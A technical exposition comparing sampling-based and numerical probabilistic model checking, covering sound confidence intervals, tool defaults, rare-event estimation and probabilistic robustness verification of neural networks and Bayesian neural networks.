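The numerical method ran out of memory at about 27 million states. PRISM compresses the rate matrix, but the computation also needs three lists, each with an eight-byte number for every state. These lists take 24 bytes per state, so 700 MB can hold them for at most 31 million states. Nested properties need a fourth list, which lowers the limit to 23 million. Sampling never ran out of memory, even on far larger models.

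A computer with 64 GB of memory could hold the three lists for about 2.7 billion states. But the polling system's number of states grows so fast that 90 times as much memory is enough for only about six more stations.

For a fixed time limit, the numerical method's running time grew in proportion to the number of states, while sampling time depended mainly on the length of the runs. In the tandem queue, messages arrive faster when the capacity n is larger, so the length of a run grew in proportion to n and the number of states in proportion to n². In the polling system, each station's arrival rate falls as stations are added, so the length of a run levelled off. The number of runs peaked sharply where the probability was very close to the threshold of 0.5.

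Steady-state detection made the numerical method faster than sampling for the tandem queue when the time limit was long. Once the numerical method's vector had stopped changing, a longer time limit required no more computation, while the simulated runs kept growing in proportion to the limit. Sampling did not lose its advantage this way in the polling system, because a run ends as soon as the server reaches station 1.

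Extra accuracy adds almost nothing to the numerical method's running time, but it increases sampling's by about as much as Wald's approximations predict. On a polling system with ten stations, cutting α and β from 10^(−2) to 10^(−4) roughly doubled the sampling time, and a hundredfold cut in δ multiplied it by a hundred. The two methods took about equally long when α = β = 10^(−4) and δ was about 0.00007. Since sampling time was inversely proportional to δ, sampling would have been about 70 times faster than the numerical method at δ = 0.005. That system has only on the order of 10,000 states, and on larger ones sampling stays faster down to smaller values of δ.

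The mixed method became faster than the purely numerical one on larger grids. Sampling can also handle systems that are not Markov chains, and it can split the runs among many processors with almost no loss of efficiency, an advantage these timings don't reflect.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) reports that later competitions between tools have also favoured sampling where the rules accept a statistical guarantee. *Tools at the frontiers of quantitative verification*, which covers the 2023 competition, describes tools for basic properties of Markov chains as mature, but those for more advanced models, such as games and systems with hidden states, as still at an early stage.

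Comparing two methods' speeds is fair only if both meet their error bounds. Sen and colleagues claimed a faster statistical method in 2004. Younes and colleagues objected that Sen's team had chosen the number of runs by hand and that the method did not bound the probability of a wrong answer. The same issue arises with estimates, where a tool can save many runs by using an interval that is too narrow.

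### Two intervals for an estimated probability

If k of N runs succeed, the estimate of the true probability p is p̂ = k/N. A 95% confidence interval around p̂ should have at least 95% coverage, meaning that at least 95% of such intervals would contain p over many repetitions of the whole procedure.

The Chernoff–Hoeffding rule for choosing N also gives an interval. Solved for the half-width, it is

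p̂ ± √(ln(2/α)/(2N)).

Okamoto proved this bound for successes and failures in 1959, and Hoeffding later extended it to other bounded quantities. The interval's width is the same for every p̂, which makes it simple but wider than necessary when p̂ is near 0 or 1.

Clopper and Pearson's interval, from 1934, keeps every value of p that the data do not contradict. Its lower end is the p at which k or more successes would have probability α/2. Its upper end is the p at which k or fewer successes would have probability α/2. Software finds both from the beta distribution:

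[B(α/2; k, N − k + 1), B(1 − α/2; k + 1, N − k)],

where B(u; a, b) is the value that a beta-distributed variable with parameters a and b stays below with probability u.

If 950 of 1,000 runs succeed, the 95% Okamoto interval is [0.907, 0.993] and the Clopper–Pearson interval is [0.935, 0.963], about a third as wide. The difference is smaller near p̂ = 0.5, where the Clopper–Pearson interval is widest. Even there, Clopper–Pearson requires 9,701 runs for a half-width of h = 0.01 at 95% confidence, while Okamoto's bound requires 18,445. Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper–Pearson for estimating probabilities and advise against Okamoto's bound.

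### What a clean batch supports

A check for failures may find none. Suppose the true failure rate is ε or more. Each sample then passes with probability at most 1 − ε, and N independent samples all pass with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. If this is no more than α, a clean batch supports the claim that the failure rate is below ε, with confidence 1 − α. The number of samples needed is therefore

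N ≥ ln α / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the right-hand side is 298.07, so 299 samples with no failures are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A slightly stricter rule, N ≥ ln(1/α)/ε, is easier to remember and gives 300.

*Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* (2026) applies both the Clopper–Pearson interval and this rule to a posterior. Each sample is a model of a physical system, and a small matrix calculation either certifies it as stable or does not. If about 3,000 samples are all certified, then at least 99.9% of the posterior is certifiable, again with 95% confidence.

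The rule puts the whole error probability α on one side because only understating the failure rate matters. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval allows only α/2 on each side, so it would need 368 failure-free samples to exclude a failure rate of 1%.

The rule also allows no failures. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 samples, and the checker must choose that plan before starting. Suppose someone draws 299 samples, sees one failure, then draws 174 more and certifies the system if none of them fail. If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the chance of certifying the system at either stage is 7.6%, not 5%.

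### Why a 95% interval can miss more than 5% of the time

Budde and colleagues call a statistical method sound if its coverage is at least the promised level for every value of the probability p. Many common methods reach that level only on average over all values of p. This is inadequate for safety checks, where p is usually close to 0 or 1 and coverage can fall far below the promised level.

The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many samples is approximately normally distributed. At 95% confidence it is

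p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N).

Suppose p = 0.99 and N = 50. All 50 runs succeed with probability 0.99^50 ≈ 0.605. When they do, p̂ = 1 and the square root is zero, so the interval contains only the point 1 and misses the true value. The coverage is therefore at most 39.5%.

Budde and colleagues found almost the same figure for an average. In their example, a system pays 1,000 with probability 0.001 and nothing otherwise, so the mean is 1. The normal 95% interval from 500 runs contained the mean only about 39% of the time, because most batches included no payment.

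The Wilson interval and several other refinements also have coverage below the stated confidence level for some values of p. Even specialists can misjudge which intervals are sound. In a preprint with the same title, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) recommended the Wilson interval with a continuity correction as sound. The published version lists it as unsound because its coverage falls slightly below the stated confidence level when that level is high and p is close to 0 or 1.

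A different fault arises when a tool recomputes an interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough. Chow and Robbins proved in 1965 that, with the normal interval, the coverage of this procedure approaches the stated confidence level as the target width shrinks to zero, but for any actual width it can be too low. The interval is narrowest when p̂ is near 0 or 1, so the tool tends to stop when chance has pushed the estimate too far towards an extreme. The Clopper–Pearson interval is sound when the number of runs is fixed in advance, but it has the same fault when used this way.

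Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove a stronger result about repeated looks. For some values of p, a standard interval recomputed forever at the same high confidence level is certain to exclude p at some point.

A tool can avoid the problem by computing N beforehand for the worst case, p̂ = 0.5. For h = 0.01 this gives 9,701 runs, but about 1,900 would be enough if p turns out to be 0.95. A two-step method avoids many of the extra runs. It spends part of α on a rough interval from a small first batch, then uses the rest for a second batch, whose size depends on the worst value in the rough interval. Jégourel and colleagues built a similar scheme on Massart's inequality, which Cardelli and colleagues used for Bayesian neural networks.

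A confidence sequence allows a tool to stop sampling at any time. It is a series of intervals, one for each N, and with probability at least 1 − α, all of them contain p. One construction adapts Wald's ratio. For each candidate value q, the checker takes the probability of each run's result according to an estimate from earlier runs, divides it by the result's probability if p = q, and multiplies these ratios together. If q is the true value, the product behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a fair game, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The checker discards q when the product exceeds 1/α, and the remaining values form the interval.

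### What the tools do by default

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of eleven statistical model checkers and then revised one of the checkers, modes. The table lists the defaults for estimating a probability. "Until narrow" means that the tool recomputes the interval as it samples and stops when the interval reaches the target width. Student's t is a variant of the normal interval that allows for uncertainty about the variance.

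| Tool | Number of runs given | Width given |
|---|---|---|
| C-SMC | Okamoto (sound) | – |
| Cosmos | Clopper–Pearson (sound) | Normal, until narrow |
| Fig | Wilson | Student's t, until narrow |
| Hypeg | – | Student's t, until narrow |
| modes, before revision | Okamoto (sound) | Chen's method |
| MultiVeStA | – | Normal, until narrow |
| Plasma Lab | Okamoto (sound) | Okamoto (sound) |
| PRISM | Student's t | Student's t, until narrow |
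| SBIP | Normal | Okamoto (sound) |
| SMC Storm | – | Chen's method |
| Uppaal SMC | Clopper–Pearson (sound) | Clopper–Pearson, until narrow |
| modes, revised | Clopper–Pearson (sound) | Clopper–Pearson, number of runs computed beforehand (sound) |

Before the revision, five of the eight tools that let users set the number of runs used a sound method for that setting, but only two of the ten that let users set the interval width did. Chen's method seems to reach the stated coverage in practice, but nobody has proved that it always does.

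Users can often change these defaults. PRISM offers the Chernoff–Hoeffding rule as an option, and its command line uses Wald's sequential test by default for threshold questions. Wald's test also checks the data after every run, but its stopping limits already allow for this. Budde and colleagues consider it sound outside its indifference region.

To see whether the faults matter in practice, they estimated average rewards or costs on 44 benchmark problems, repeating each analysis 5,000 times at 95% confidence. With 1,000 runs per analysis, the normal interval had significantly low coverage on 10 problems. Its coverage averaged 94.6%, with a low of 90.8%. Stopping once the interval was narrow gave significantly low coverage on 16 problems, with a low of 72.3%.

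So the shortfall is often small, but a user who does not already know the answer cannot easily tell which case applies. Intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, by contrast, practically always contained the true value, but when the interval width was given, sampling did not finish within ten minutes on 39 of the 44 problems.

### Averages, quantiles and tails

A success probability is an average of zeros and ones. Other properties concern quantities such as a cost or the time until a failure, where the average can hide a bad tail. Let F(x) be the probability that the quantity is at most x, and let F̂(x) be the proportion of the N samples that are at most x. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − α,

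|F̂(x) − F(x)| ≤ Δ for every x, where Δ = √(ln(2/α)/(2N)).

Δ equals Okamoto's half-width, which is 0.043 with 1,000 samples and 95% confidence. Okamoto's bound applies to one threshold x chosen in advance, while the DKW inequality covers all thresholds at once with no extra samples.

The resulting band also gives bounds on the average if the quantity lies between a and b. The lower bound is the sample average after moving the largest 4.3% of the samples down to a, and the upper bound is the sample average after moving the smallest 4.3% up to b. This interval is never wider than the one from Hoeffding's inequality and can be half as wide. In tests with 500,000 runs, Budde and colleagues found it narrower by a factor of 1.72 on average.

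If no upper limit b is known, the method gives only a lower bound on the average. As with the system that returns 1,000 once in a thousand runs, the samples may miss a rare value, and without b that value could be arbitrarily large.

*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses the band to bound other summaries of the distribution. One is the t-quantile, the smallest v for which the quantity X is at most v with probability at least t. Another is the conditional value-at-risk, here the average of the lowest share t of outcomes. A third is entropic risk, −(1/c) ln E[e^(−cX)] for a constant c > 0, which gives low outcomes more weight than a plain average. All these bounds hold whenever the band contains F, so a user can report several without dividing α among them.

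They tried the method on a coupon-collecting model with 17 billion states. From 1,000 runs, they estimated the 0.3-quantile of the number of draws as 10, with the interval [10, 11], and the average of the lowest 30% of outcomes as 8.71, with the interval [7.28, 9.21]. They estimated the overall average as 12.90 but could guarantee only that it was at least 11.82.

More samples do not always narrow the bounds on a quantile. If a quantity is equally likely to be 1 or 2, its median by this definition is 1. The true F(1) is exactly 0.5, and the lower edge of a valid band is always below 0.5, so the upper bound on the median stays at 2 however many samples the checker draws.

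The inequality requires only independent samples of a number, so it would also apply to networks drawn from a posterior. The number could be, for instance, each network's smallest margin between the right class and the others on a region T.

### Rare events

Plain sampling is a poor way to measure very small probabilities. If an event has probability p of one in a million, it first occurs after a million runs on average. Estimating p to within 10% at 95% confidence takes about 384 million runs, by the normal approximation. Showing only that p is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs in which the event never occurs. The numerical method needs only a tolerance η well below p.

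Importance splitting makes rare events easier to reach by breaking the path to them into stages. In a queue, the stages might be successive numbers of waiting messages. Whenever a run reaches a new stage, the simulator makes several copies and continues each one independently. If each of six stages has probability 0.1 given the one before, the event has probability 10^(−6), but the simulator only has to estimate probabilities of about 0.1. The modes tool includes this method. The method works badly if the stages are a poor measure of progress, because most copies then follow paths that never reach the event.

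Importance sampling changes the system's probabilities so that a rare event becomes common, then weights each occurrence to correct for the change. If the event has probability 0.1 in the altered system instead of 10^(−6), each occurrence counts as 10^(−5) instead of 1, and the average is still 10^(−6). In a system with many random steps, the weight depends on the whole run, so a bad choice of altered probabilities produces a few runs with enormous weights and makes the estimate unreliable.

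Either method can produce results other than 0 and 1, so the Clopper–Pearson interval no longer applies. Depending on the method, the results may have no known upper limit. In their preprint, Budde and colleagues left sound intervals for rare events as future work.

### Systems with unresolved choices

Sampling also requires every choice in the system to be random. A Markov decision process is a Markov chain with additional choices, called actions, whose probabilities the model does not specify. The actions might represent the decisions of a controller or an attacker. The probability of reaching a goal depends on the strategy that selects the actions, so the system has a highest and a lowest probability instead of a single one.

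Numerical methods handle this by taking the best action in every state. Starting from 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, they repeatedly apply

V(s) ← max_a Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′),

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The values rise towards the highest probability of reaching the goal.

When a model leaves the choice of action open, PRISM's simulator picks uniformly at random and displays a warning. The resulting estimate can be far from the worst case. Suppose a system fails only if an attacker makes the right choice between two actions ten times in a row. An attacker who knows the sequence always succeeds, but random choices succeed with probability 1/1,024. A confidence interval around 1/1,024 would be correct for the random strategy but would not bound the worst-case probability of failure, which is 1.

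One remedy is to draw many strategies at random and simulate each. This uses little memory, but the best strategy found gives only a lower bound on the highest probability. The highest of many estimates also tends to be too high, so the error bounds must account for the number of strategies. Another remedy is to learn good strategies from the simulated runs, but a better one may still exist.

A third approach can bound V from both sides. The checker uses runs to put an interval around each unknown transition probability, then numerically computes the lowest and highest values of V consistent with all the intervals. If these two values are too far apart, it collects more runs and repeats. It needs more memory than plain sampling because it has to store the states and transitions. People usually choose this approach because the transition probabilities are unknown.

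Kueffner and colleagues found that six of seven earlier methods of this kind reused the full error probability α in every round, which invalidates their proofs. The seventh divided α among the rounds in theory, but its program did not. They replaced the intervals with confidence sequences and compared 20 variants on a set of benchmark models. On average, the repaired seventh method needed 50 times as many samples as the best variant for each model. Their own best method, which tests the value V directly instead of estimating each transition, needed 1.3 times as many.

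## What can be guaranteed for a fixed network when its inputs are random?

Random-input robustness measures how often a network fails on inputs drawn from a distribution that the user chooses, such as a photograph plus random sensor noise. A deterministic verifier refutes local robustness by finding a single adversarial example, but that example doesn't show whether the network fails on one input in ten or one in a billion.

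The sampling and numerical methods of probabilistic model checking can both be used for a fixed network with random inputs. A sampler draws inputs, runs the network on each and counts the failures, as a statistical model checker counts failed runs. A numerical method divides the inputs into regions, proves what the network does in each one and adds up their probabilities.

### Sampling the inputs

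Sampling does not require access to the network's weights. The number of samples needed depends on the required precision, not on the size of the network or its input, and a careless choice of method can make that number very large.

Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, considered the problem of checking whether at most 10% of the inputs around an image are adversarial, with a precision of 0.1 percentage points and an error probability of 0.01. The simple estimation rule they considered requires 55 million samples, which would take more than 1,083 hours on a graphics processor for an image classifier with 152 layers. The tighter Chernoff–Hoeffding rule requires 10.6 million samples for the same precision, but even that would take about 200 hours.

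Their tool, PROVERO, tests the threshold θ instead. It limits both error probabilities to δ, and its indifference region runs from θ to θ + η instead of surrounding θ. In the example, Wald's sequential test would need about 4,100 samples if none were adversarial, and about 815,000 on average if the true share were exactly 10%. Baluta and colleagues report that PROVERO handles large image classifiers within an hour.

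A threshold of 10% is far too high for most safety purposes, but very low failure rates again raise the problem of estimating rare events. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted importance splitting to neural networks. In a queue, the method can follow the system's progress towards a rare event over time. A single run of a classifier has no such history, so they used a score s(x), the highest output among the wrong classes minus the output of the right class. The score is negative when the network is right and reaches zero when it errs.

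The method draws N inputs and sorts them by score. It sets the first level so that a chosen fraction of the inputs, say 10%, lie above it, and discards the rest. It then copies the remaining inputs until there are N again. Because this creates duplicates, it moves each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that would take the copy below the level. These steps spread the copies over the region above the level according to the input distribution. The method then sets a second level from the new scores and repeats the process until a level reaches zero. The product of the fractions kept at each level estimates the failure probability.

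With 1,000 inputs, 10% of them kept at each level, and 100 steps per input, estimating a failure probability of 10^(−6) takes roughly half a million runs of the network. Plain sampling with that many runs would have about an even chance of producing no failures.

If the network never fails, the levels approach zero without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a preset minimum and report the probability as zero. This conclusion is statistical and does not prove local robustness, but any failure the method finds is a real adversarial example.

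As with a queue, the method works badly if the score measures progress poorly. If the network's margin falls gradually in some harmless direction, the surviving copies gather there and can miss a small pocket of errors elsewhere.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses random inputs to guarantee that the answer stays the same at every input within a certain distance of a given one. It replaces the original network f with a smoothed classifier, which adds random noise to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the most common class.

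Let p be the probability that f returns class A when normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ in every pixel, is added to x. If an attacker moves x by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some of the cloud may leave the part of the input space where f returns A. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the loss is greatest when this part has a flat border at right angles to the move. Class A's share of the vote after the move is therefore at least

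Φ(Φ^(−1)(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ^(−1) is its inverse. Class A is certain to win while its share exceeds one half, which is the case whenever

r < σ Φ^(−1)(p).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, it is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. If the runner-up's share is known to be at most p_B, the radius can be increased to (σ/2)[Φ^(−1)(p) − Φ^(−1)(p_B)]. The two formulas agree when p_B = 1 − p.

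Only p needs to be estimated by sampling. The checker runs f on N noisy copies of x, computes a Clopper-Pearson lower confidence limit for p, and puts that limit into the formula. If the limit is one half or less, there is no certificate. With probability at most α, the limit exceeds the true p and the radius may be too large. If the limit does not exceed p, the certificate covers every input within the radius, including inputs that no sample came near. It can cover them because the noise distributions around two nearby inputs overlap almost completely, so the shares of the vote change only slowly as the input moves. A very small region where f makes errors therefore hardly affects the vote.

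Suppose all 1,000 noisy copies return class A and α = 0.001. The lower limit for p is then 0.9931, and with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is 0.62. If there are 100,000 copies and all return A, the radius grows only to 0.95. The radius is a straight-line distance. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 2/255 moves the picture by 0.43, and changing them by 8/255 moves it by 1.74. Both certificates therefore cover every change of up to 2/255 per value, but neither covers every change of up to 8/255. A larger σ would extend the radius if p stayed the same, but f would have to recognise noisier pictures.

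The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to f, which may still have adversarial examples close to x. It also assumes an exact vote. In practice, the smoothed classifier estimates the vote from a finite number of noisy copies, so each answer takes a lot of computation and has an additional small probability of error.

Baluta and colleagues point out that smoothing changes which networks are desirable. They compare two classifiers. The first has no adversarial example close to x but errs on most inputs slightly farther away. The second has an adversarial example very close to x but few others. The first scores better on a worst-case measure, but smoothing gives the wrong answer at x for the first and the right answer for the second, because the vote depends on how common the errors are.

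### Adding up proved regions

The numerical approach extends the branch and bound of deterministic verifiers. Suppose a network has one input, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and is safe whenever the input is below 0.7. The verifier is given the network's weights but not this threshold. It cuts the range in half and proves that [0, 0.5] is safe, so the probability of a safe answer is at least 0.5. It cannot prove [0.5, 1] safe or unsafe, so it cuts that in half too and proves that [0.75, 1] is unsafe, which lowers the upper bound to 0.75. After another cut, it proves that [0.5, 0.625] is safe. The probability now lies between 0.625 and 0.75, and further cuts narrow the gap.

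These bounds are certain and hold whenever the program stops. The gap between them is the total probability of the undecided boxes, most of which are crossed by the border between safe and unsafe inputs. With one input, the border crosses only one box, but with d inputs it is a surface, and halving the width of the boxes along it multiplies their number by about 2^(d−1). That factor is 16 for five inputs and 256 for nine. For the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, no computer could process that many boxes.

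*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents PV, a program that implements this method. At each step, PV takes the undecided boxes with the highest probability, bounds the network's output on each using linear bound propagation, and splits those that remain undecided. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities that each input lies within its range. For correlated normal inputs, PV adds a linear layer before the network to turn independent inputs into correlated ones.

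PV's bounds are provably valid. With a suitable rule for choosing splits, they also provably converge to the true probability, provided that the inputs exactly on the border have probability zero. The splitting rule that worked best in tests of PV does not meet the convergence proof's conditions, but a slight variant does. PV ignores rounding errors, so its bounds are certain only for exact arithmetic.

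One of their tests used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 units. The table gives the share of uniformly distributed inputs on which three of these networks violate a safety property. The program ProVe_SLR computes this share exactly, while ε-ProVe uses sampling to give an upper bound with 99.9% confidence.

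| Network | PV, 10 seconds | PV, 1 hour | ProVe_SLR | ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17–2.92% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% in 8 h 46 min | at most 3.61% in 65 s |
| 4,9 | 0–3.31% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% in 12 h 21 min | at most 0.73% in 20 s |
| 5,8 | 0.90–4.13% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% in 4 h 35 min | at most 4.52% in 57 s |

PV's certain upper bound after ten seconds is tighter than ε-ProVe's statistical one on two of the three networks. But sampling can do better than ε-ProVe. By the normal approximation, about 150,000 random inputs are enough to estimate the 1.43% to within 0.1 points at 99.9% confidence, and a network this small processes them in seconds. After an hour, PV's interval for the same network is still 0.63 points wide, but it has none of the 0.1% chance of error that remains with sampling.

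Boetius and colleagues also measured robustness to noise on one ACAS Xu network. They chose 25 reference inputs at random, let two of the five input values vary by up to 5% of their range, and bounded the probability of each of the five possible answers. PV averaged 21 seconds per problem across these 125 problems. SpaceScanner, an earlier exact method, had averaged 33 minutes on faster hardware.

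On a different task, checking whether an income predictor treats men and women alike, PV finished within half an hour for up to seven input variables. With eight, which have 2.4 billion possible combinations of values, it exceeded its one-hour limit.

### Larger inputs

PROVEN (Weng et al., 2019) uses bound propagation once, without dividing the input space, to find a linear function of the input that never exceeds the network's margin. If the noise is normal, the value of this function is also normal, so the probability that it is positive is easy to compute. For example, if its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1, it is positive with probability 0.977, and the network is right at least that often. The calculation takes a fraction of a second even for images, but PROVEN cannot tighten a bound that is too loose.

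Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, improve such bounds by splitting on the network's units instead of its inputs. A ReLU unit is linear on each side of zero, so fixing the sign of its incoming value removes one source of looseness. The program computes new linear bounds for each sign and adds up the probabilities. The process must end because the network has finitely many units, although the number of cases can double with every split.

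Each program had two minutes per problem, on a fast graphics processor, to decide whether the right class beats one other class, chosen at random, on at least 95% of noisy copies of an input. The table shows how often each program reached a verdict. For BaB-prob, it shows the result from the better of two splitting strategies on each test.

| Test | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
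| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| Text classifiers | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 units | 784 | 23% | 23% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |

Splitting on units suits large inputs and splitting on inputs suits small ones. BaB-prob solved the problems on the six-layer MNIST network in 6 seconds on average, but the noise in the image tests was very weak. For MNIST, 99.7% of the noise lay within a ball of radius 0.02. If that radius is a straight-line distance and pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical pixel changed by less than a fifth of one brightness step.

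A more serious reservation is that the certificates in Wang and Tsiotras's experiments are statistical. Fixing the signs of units produces regions with slanted sides, whose probabilities are hard to compute when there are many inputs, so they estimated each probability from 100,000 random samples. They report a confidence above 99.99% in more than 99.5% of the solved cases. But the program checks its estimates after every split and stops when they cross the threshold, and the confidence formula does not account for these repeated checks.

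Direct sampling can answer the same question with much less computation. If the network were right on less than 95% of noisy copies, the chance of 180 correct answers in a row would be below 0.0001. BaB-prob could improve on sampling by giving certainty, but only if it computed the probabilities of its regions exactly.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, kept the boxes and their certain bounds but chose the cuts better. Their program draws random inputs in the most probable undecided box, favouring those whose outputs are close to the border between safe and unsafe. It then fits a regression tree to these samples to find cuts that separate high values from low ones. A deterministic verifier checks each resulting box. Because the samples influence only where the cuts go, an unlucky draw slows the program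 but cannot make a bound wrong.

On nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, their upper and lower bounds differed by 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points after 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, an exact-propagation method limited to ReLU networks, left gaps of 4.6 to 12.0 points after 145 to 747 seconds, though it ran on CPUs and their method ran on a GPU. Plain branch and bound, which always halves the longest side, did not finish within two hours. PV normally uses a more complex rule, so this result is weak evidence of how PV would perform.

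Even on a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap ranged from 8 to 65 points in four tests, compared with 36 to 83 for ProbStar. A guarantee with a 65-point gap is certain but of little use. In these tests, Li and colleagues left regions with a probability below 0.001 undecided. They acknowledge that the number of boxes still grows exponentially in the worst case.

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, replaced part of the proof with sampling. Their method runs the network on random inputs from T, records the lowest and highest value that each unit takes, and uses these observed ranges in bound propagation instead of the wider, proved ones. The radius it certified, with at least 99% confidence, was up to 3.31 times PROVEN's and up to 2.26 times that of randomised smoothing.

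The comparison with smoothing is uneven, though, because the basic guarantee allows a small fraction of T to fall outside the observed ranges, and that fraction could contain an adversarial example. Marzari and colleagues also use extreme value theory to bound how far the true extremes are likely to lie beyond the observed ones.

### Does a tiny unsafe region matter?

If one millionth of T is unsafe, the 299 random samples that suffice for a bound of 1% all miss the unsafe part with probability 0.9997. A bound of 10^(−6) takes about 3 million samples, all of them safe. An attacker who follows the network's gradients may reach the unsafe part within a few hundred steps. *Get Global Guarantees* raises this objection to probabilistic methods in general and warns that their approximations can overlook critical adversarial inputs and overstate robustness.

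Certain bounds limit only the size of the unsafe part, so they do not resolve the objection. Randomised smoothing resolves it, but only for the smoothed classifier.

The usual reply is that rain and sensor noise hit a network's weak points by chance, not because an adversary chose them, so what matters is how often this happens. Webb and colleagues argue that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, and that any large network for recognising objects on the road is unlikely to be perfectly robust. A manufacturer who learns only that an adversarial example exists cannot tell whether the network is nearly safe or dangerous. Marzari and colleagues make a similar point about worst-case proofs, in which one altered pixel matters as much as a large unsafe region.

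There is also some evidence that the two measures are related. Baluta and colleagues found that the largest radius at which adversarial inputs remain rarer than a low threshold correlated strongly with the distance at which standard attacks succeed. This correlation helps in comparing networks but does not guarantee that any particular network will resist attacks.

The reply is sound when nobody is attacking, with two qualifications. The first is that a small failure probability matters more when the network runs often. If a car's camera took 30 pictures a second and each picture independently had a failure probability of 10^(−6), there would be a failure about every nine hours of driving on average.

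The guarantee also holds only for the stated distribution, and when the network has many inputs, even a small change in the distribution can matter. Suppose the check used uniform noise of up to ±ε in each of 784 pixels, but the real noise reaches only ±0.9ε. The real noise then lies in a smaller box with only 0.9^784, or about 10^(−36), of the volume of the one that was checked. A network could fail everywhere in the smaller box, even though the noise there is weaker, and still pass any feasible number of random checks in the larger one. Trained networks are unlikely to behave this way, but the guarantee does not exclude it.

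### Random inputs and random weights

All these results describe one set of weights, not the others that the same training could have produced. Baluta and colleagues note that their procedure also accepts random networks, including BNNs. However, drawing new weights with each input does not show how failures are distributed across networks. Suppose the procedure finds a failure rate of 1% for a BNN. If 1% of the networks in the posterior fail on every input in T and the rest never fail, P_safe is 0.99. If every network instead fails on its own 1% of the inputs, P_safe is 0. To distinguish these cases, a checker has to draw a network and keep its weights fixed while examining all of T before drawing the next.

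## How is statistical model checking applied to a Bayesian neural network?

Drawing one set of weights from a BNN's posterior gives an ordinary network with fixed weights. A deterministic verifier can decide whether that network fails anywhere in T. A statistical model checker can then count the results from many draws, as it would count successful and failed simulation runs. Cardelli and colleagues developed this approach in 2019 and tested it on images of digits and traffic signs.

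### What counts as a failure

Cardelli and colleagues define two kinds of failure. Their Problem 1 asks how likely it is that a network's class probabilities change by more than a tolerance d somewhere in T:

p1 = Prob[|σ(f_w(x)) − σ(f_w(x*))| > d for some x ∈ T], with w drawn from p(w | D).

Here x* is the test input, σ(f_w(x)) is the vector of class probabilities that the network outputs at x, and the bars denote a chosen measure of distance between two such vectors. T can be any bounded set and need not contain x*.

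The definition compares each network's outputs only with each other, so a network that makes the same error throughout T satisfies it. The tolerance also doesn't determine whether the predicted class changes. With two classes, a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the prediction, but a fall from 0.99 to 0.70 does not. p1 accounts only for uncertainty about the weights, which the literature calls model uncertainty.

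Problem 2 concerns the class itself, but the class is drawn at random instead of being the most probable one. If a network gives "warning sign" a probability of 0.7, the drawn class m(x) is "warning sign" 70% of the time. The quantity is

p2 = Prob[m(x) ≠ m(x*) for some x ∈ T].

This adds data uncertainty, the noise in the labels, to model uncertainty. An input for which all classes are about equally probable therefore gets a low safety score, even if the network's output hardly changes within T.

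Read literally, this definition calls for a separate draw at every point of T, which would make a change almost certain because T usually contains infinitely many points. The procedure instead draws a class at x* and checks only the point of T where that class is least probable.

The result can still differ greatly from local robustness. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and a network gives A a probability of 0.9 at x* and between 0.6 and 0.95 elsewhere in T. The network is locally robust because A is the more likely class throughout T. But if the draw at x* is A, which has probability 0.9, the draw at A's worst point differs with probability 0.4. If the draw at x* is B, which has probability 0.1, the draw at B's worst point differs with probability 0.95. The network therefore counts as a failure with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.455.

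Neither p1 nor p2 is simply 1 − P_safe. But the sampling procedure does not depend on the property, so it can also estimate P_safe if the verifier checks whether the correct class has the highest score throughout T.

### How many networks to draw

Each draw requires a verification, which can be slow, so the number of draws matters more than it does for a cheap simulation. Cardelli and colleagues wanted an estimate within h = 0.075 of the true failure probability p, except with probability α = 0.075. The Chernoff–Hoeffding rule gives

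N = ln(2/0.075)/(2 × 0.075²) = 3.283/0.01125 = 291.9,

so 292 networks are enough for any p.

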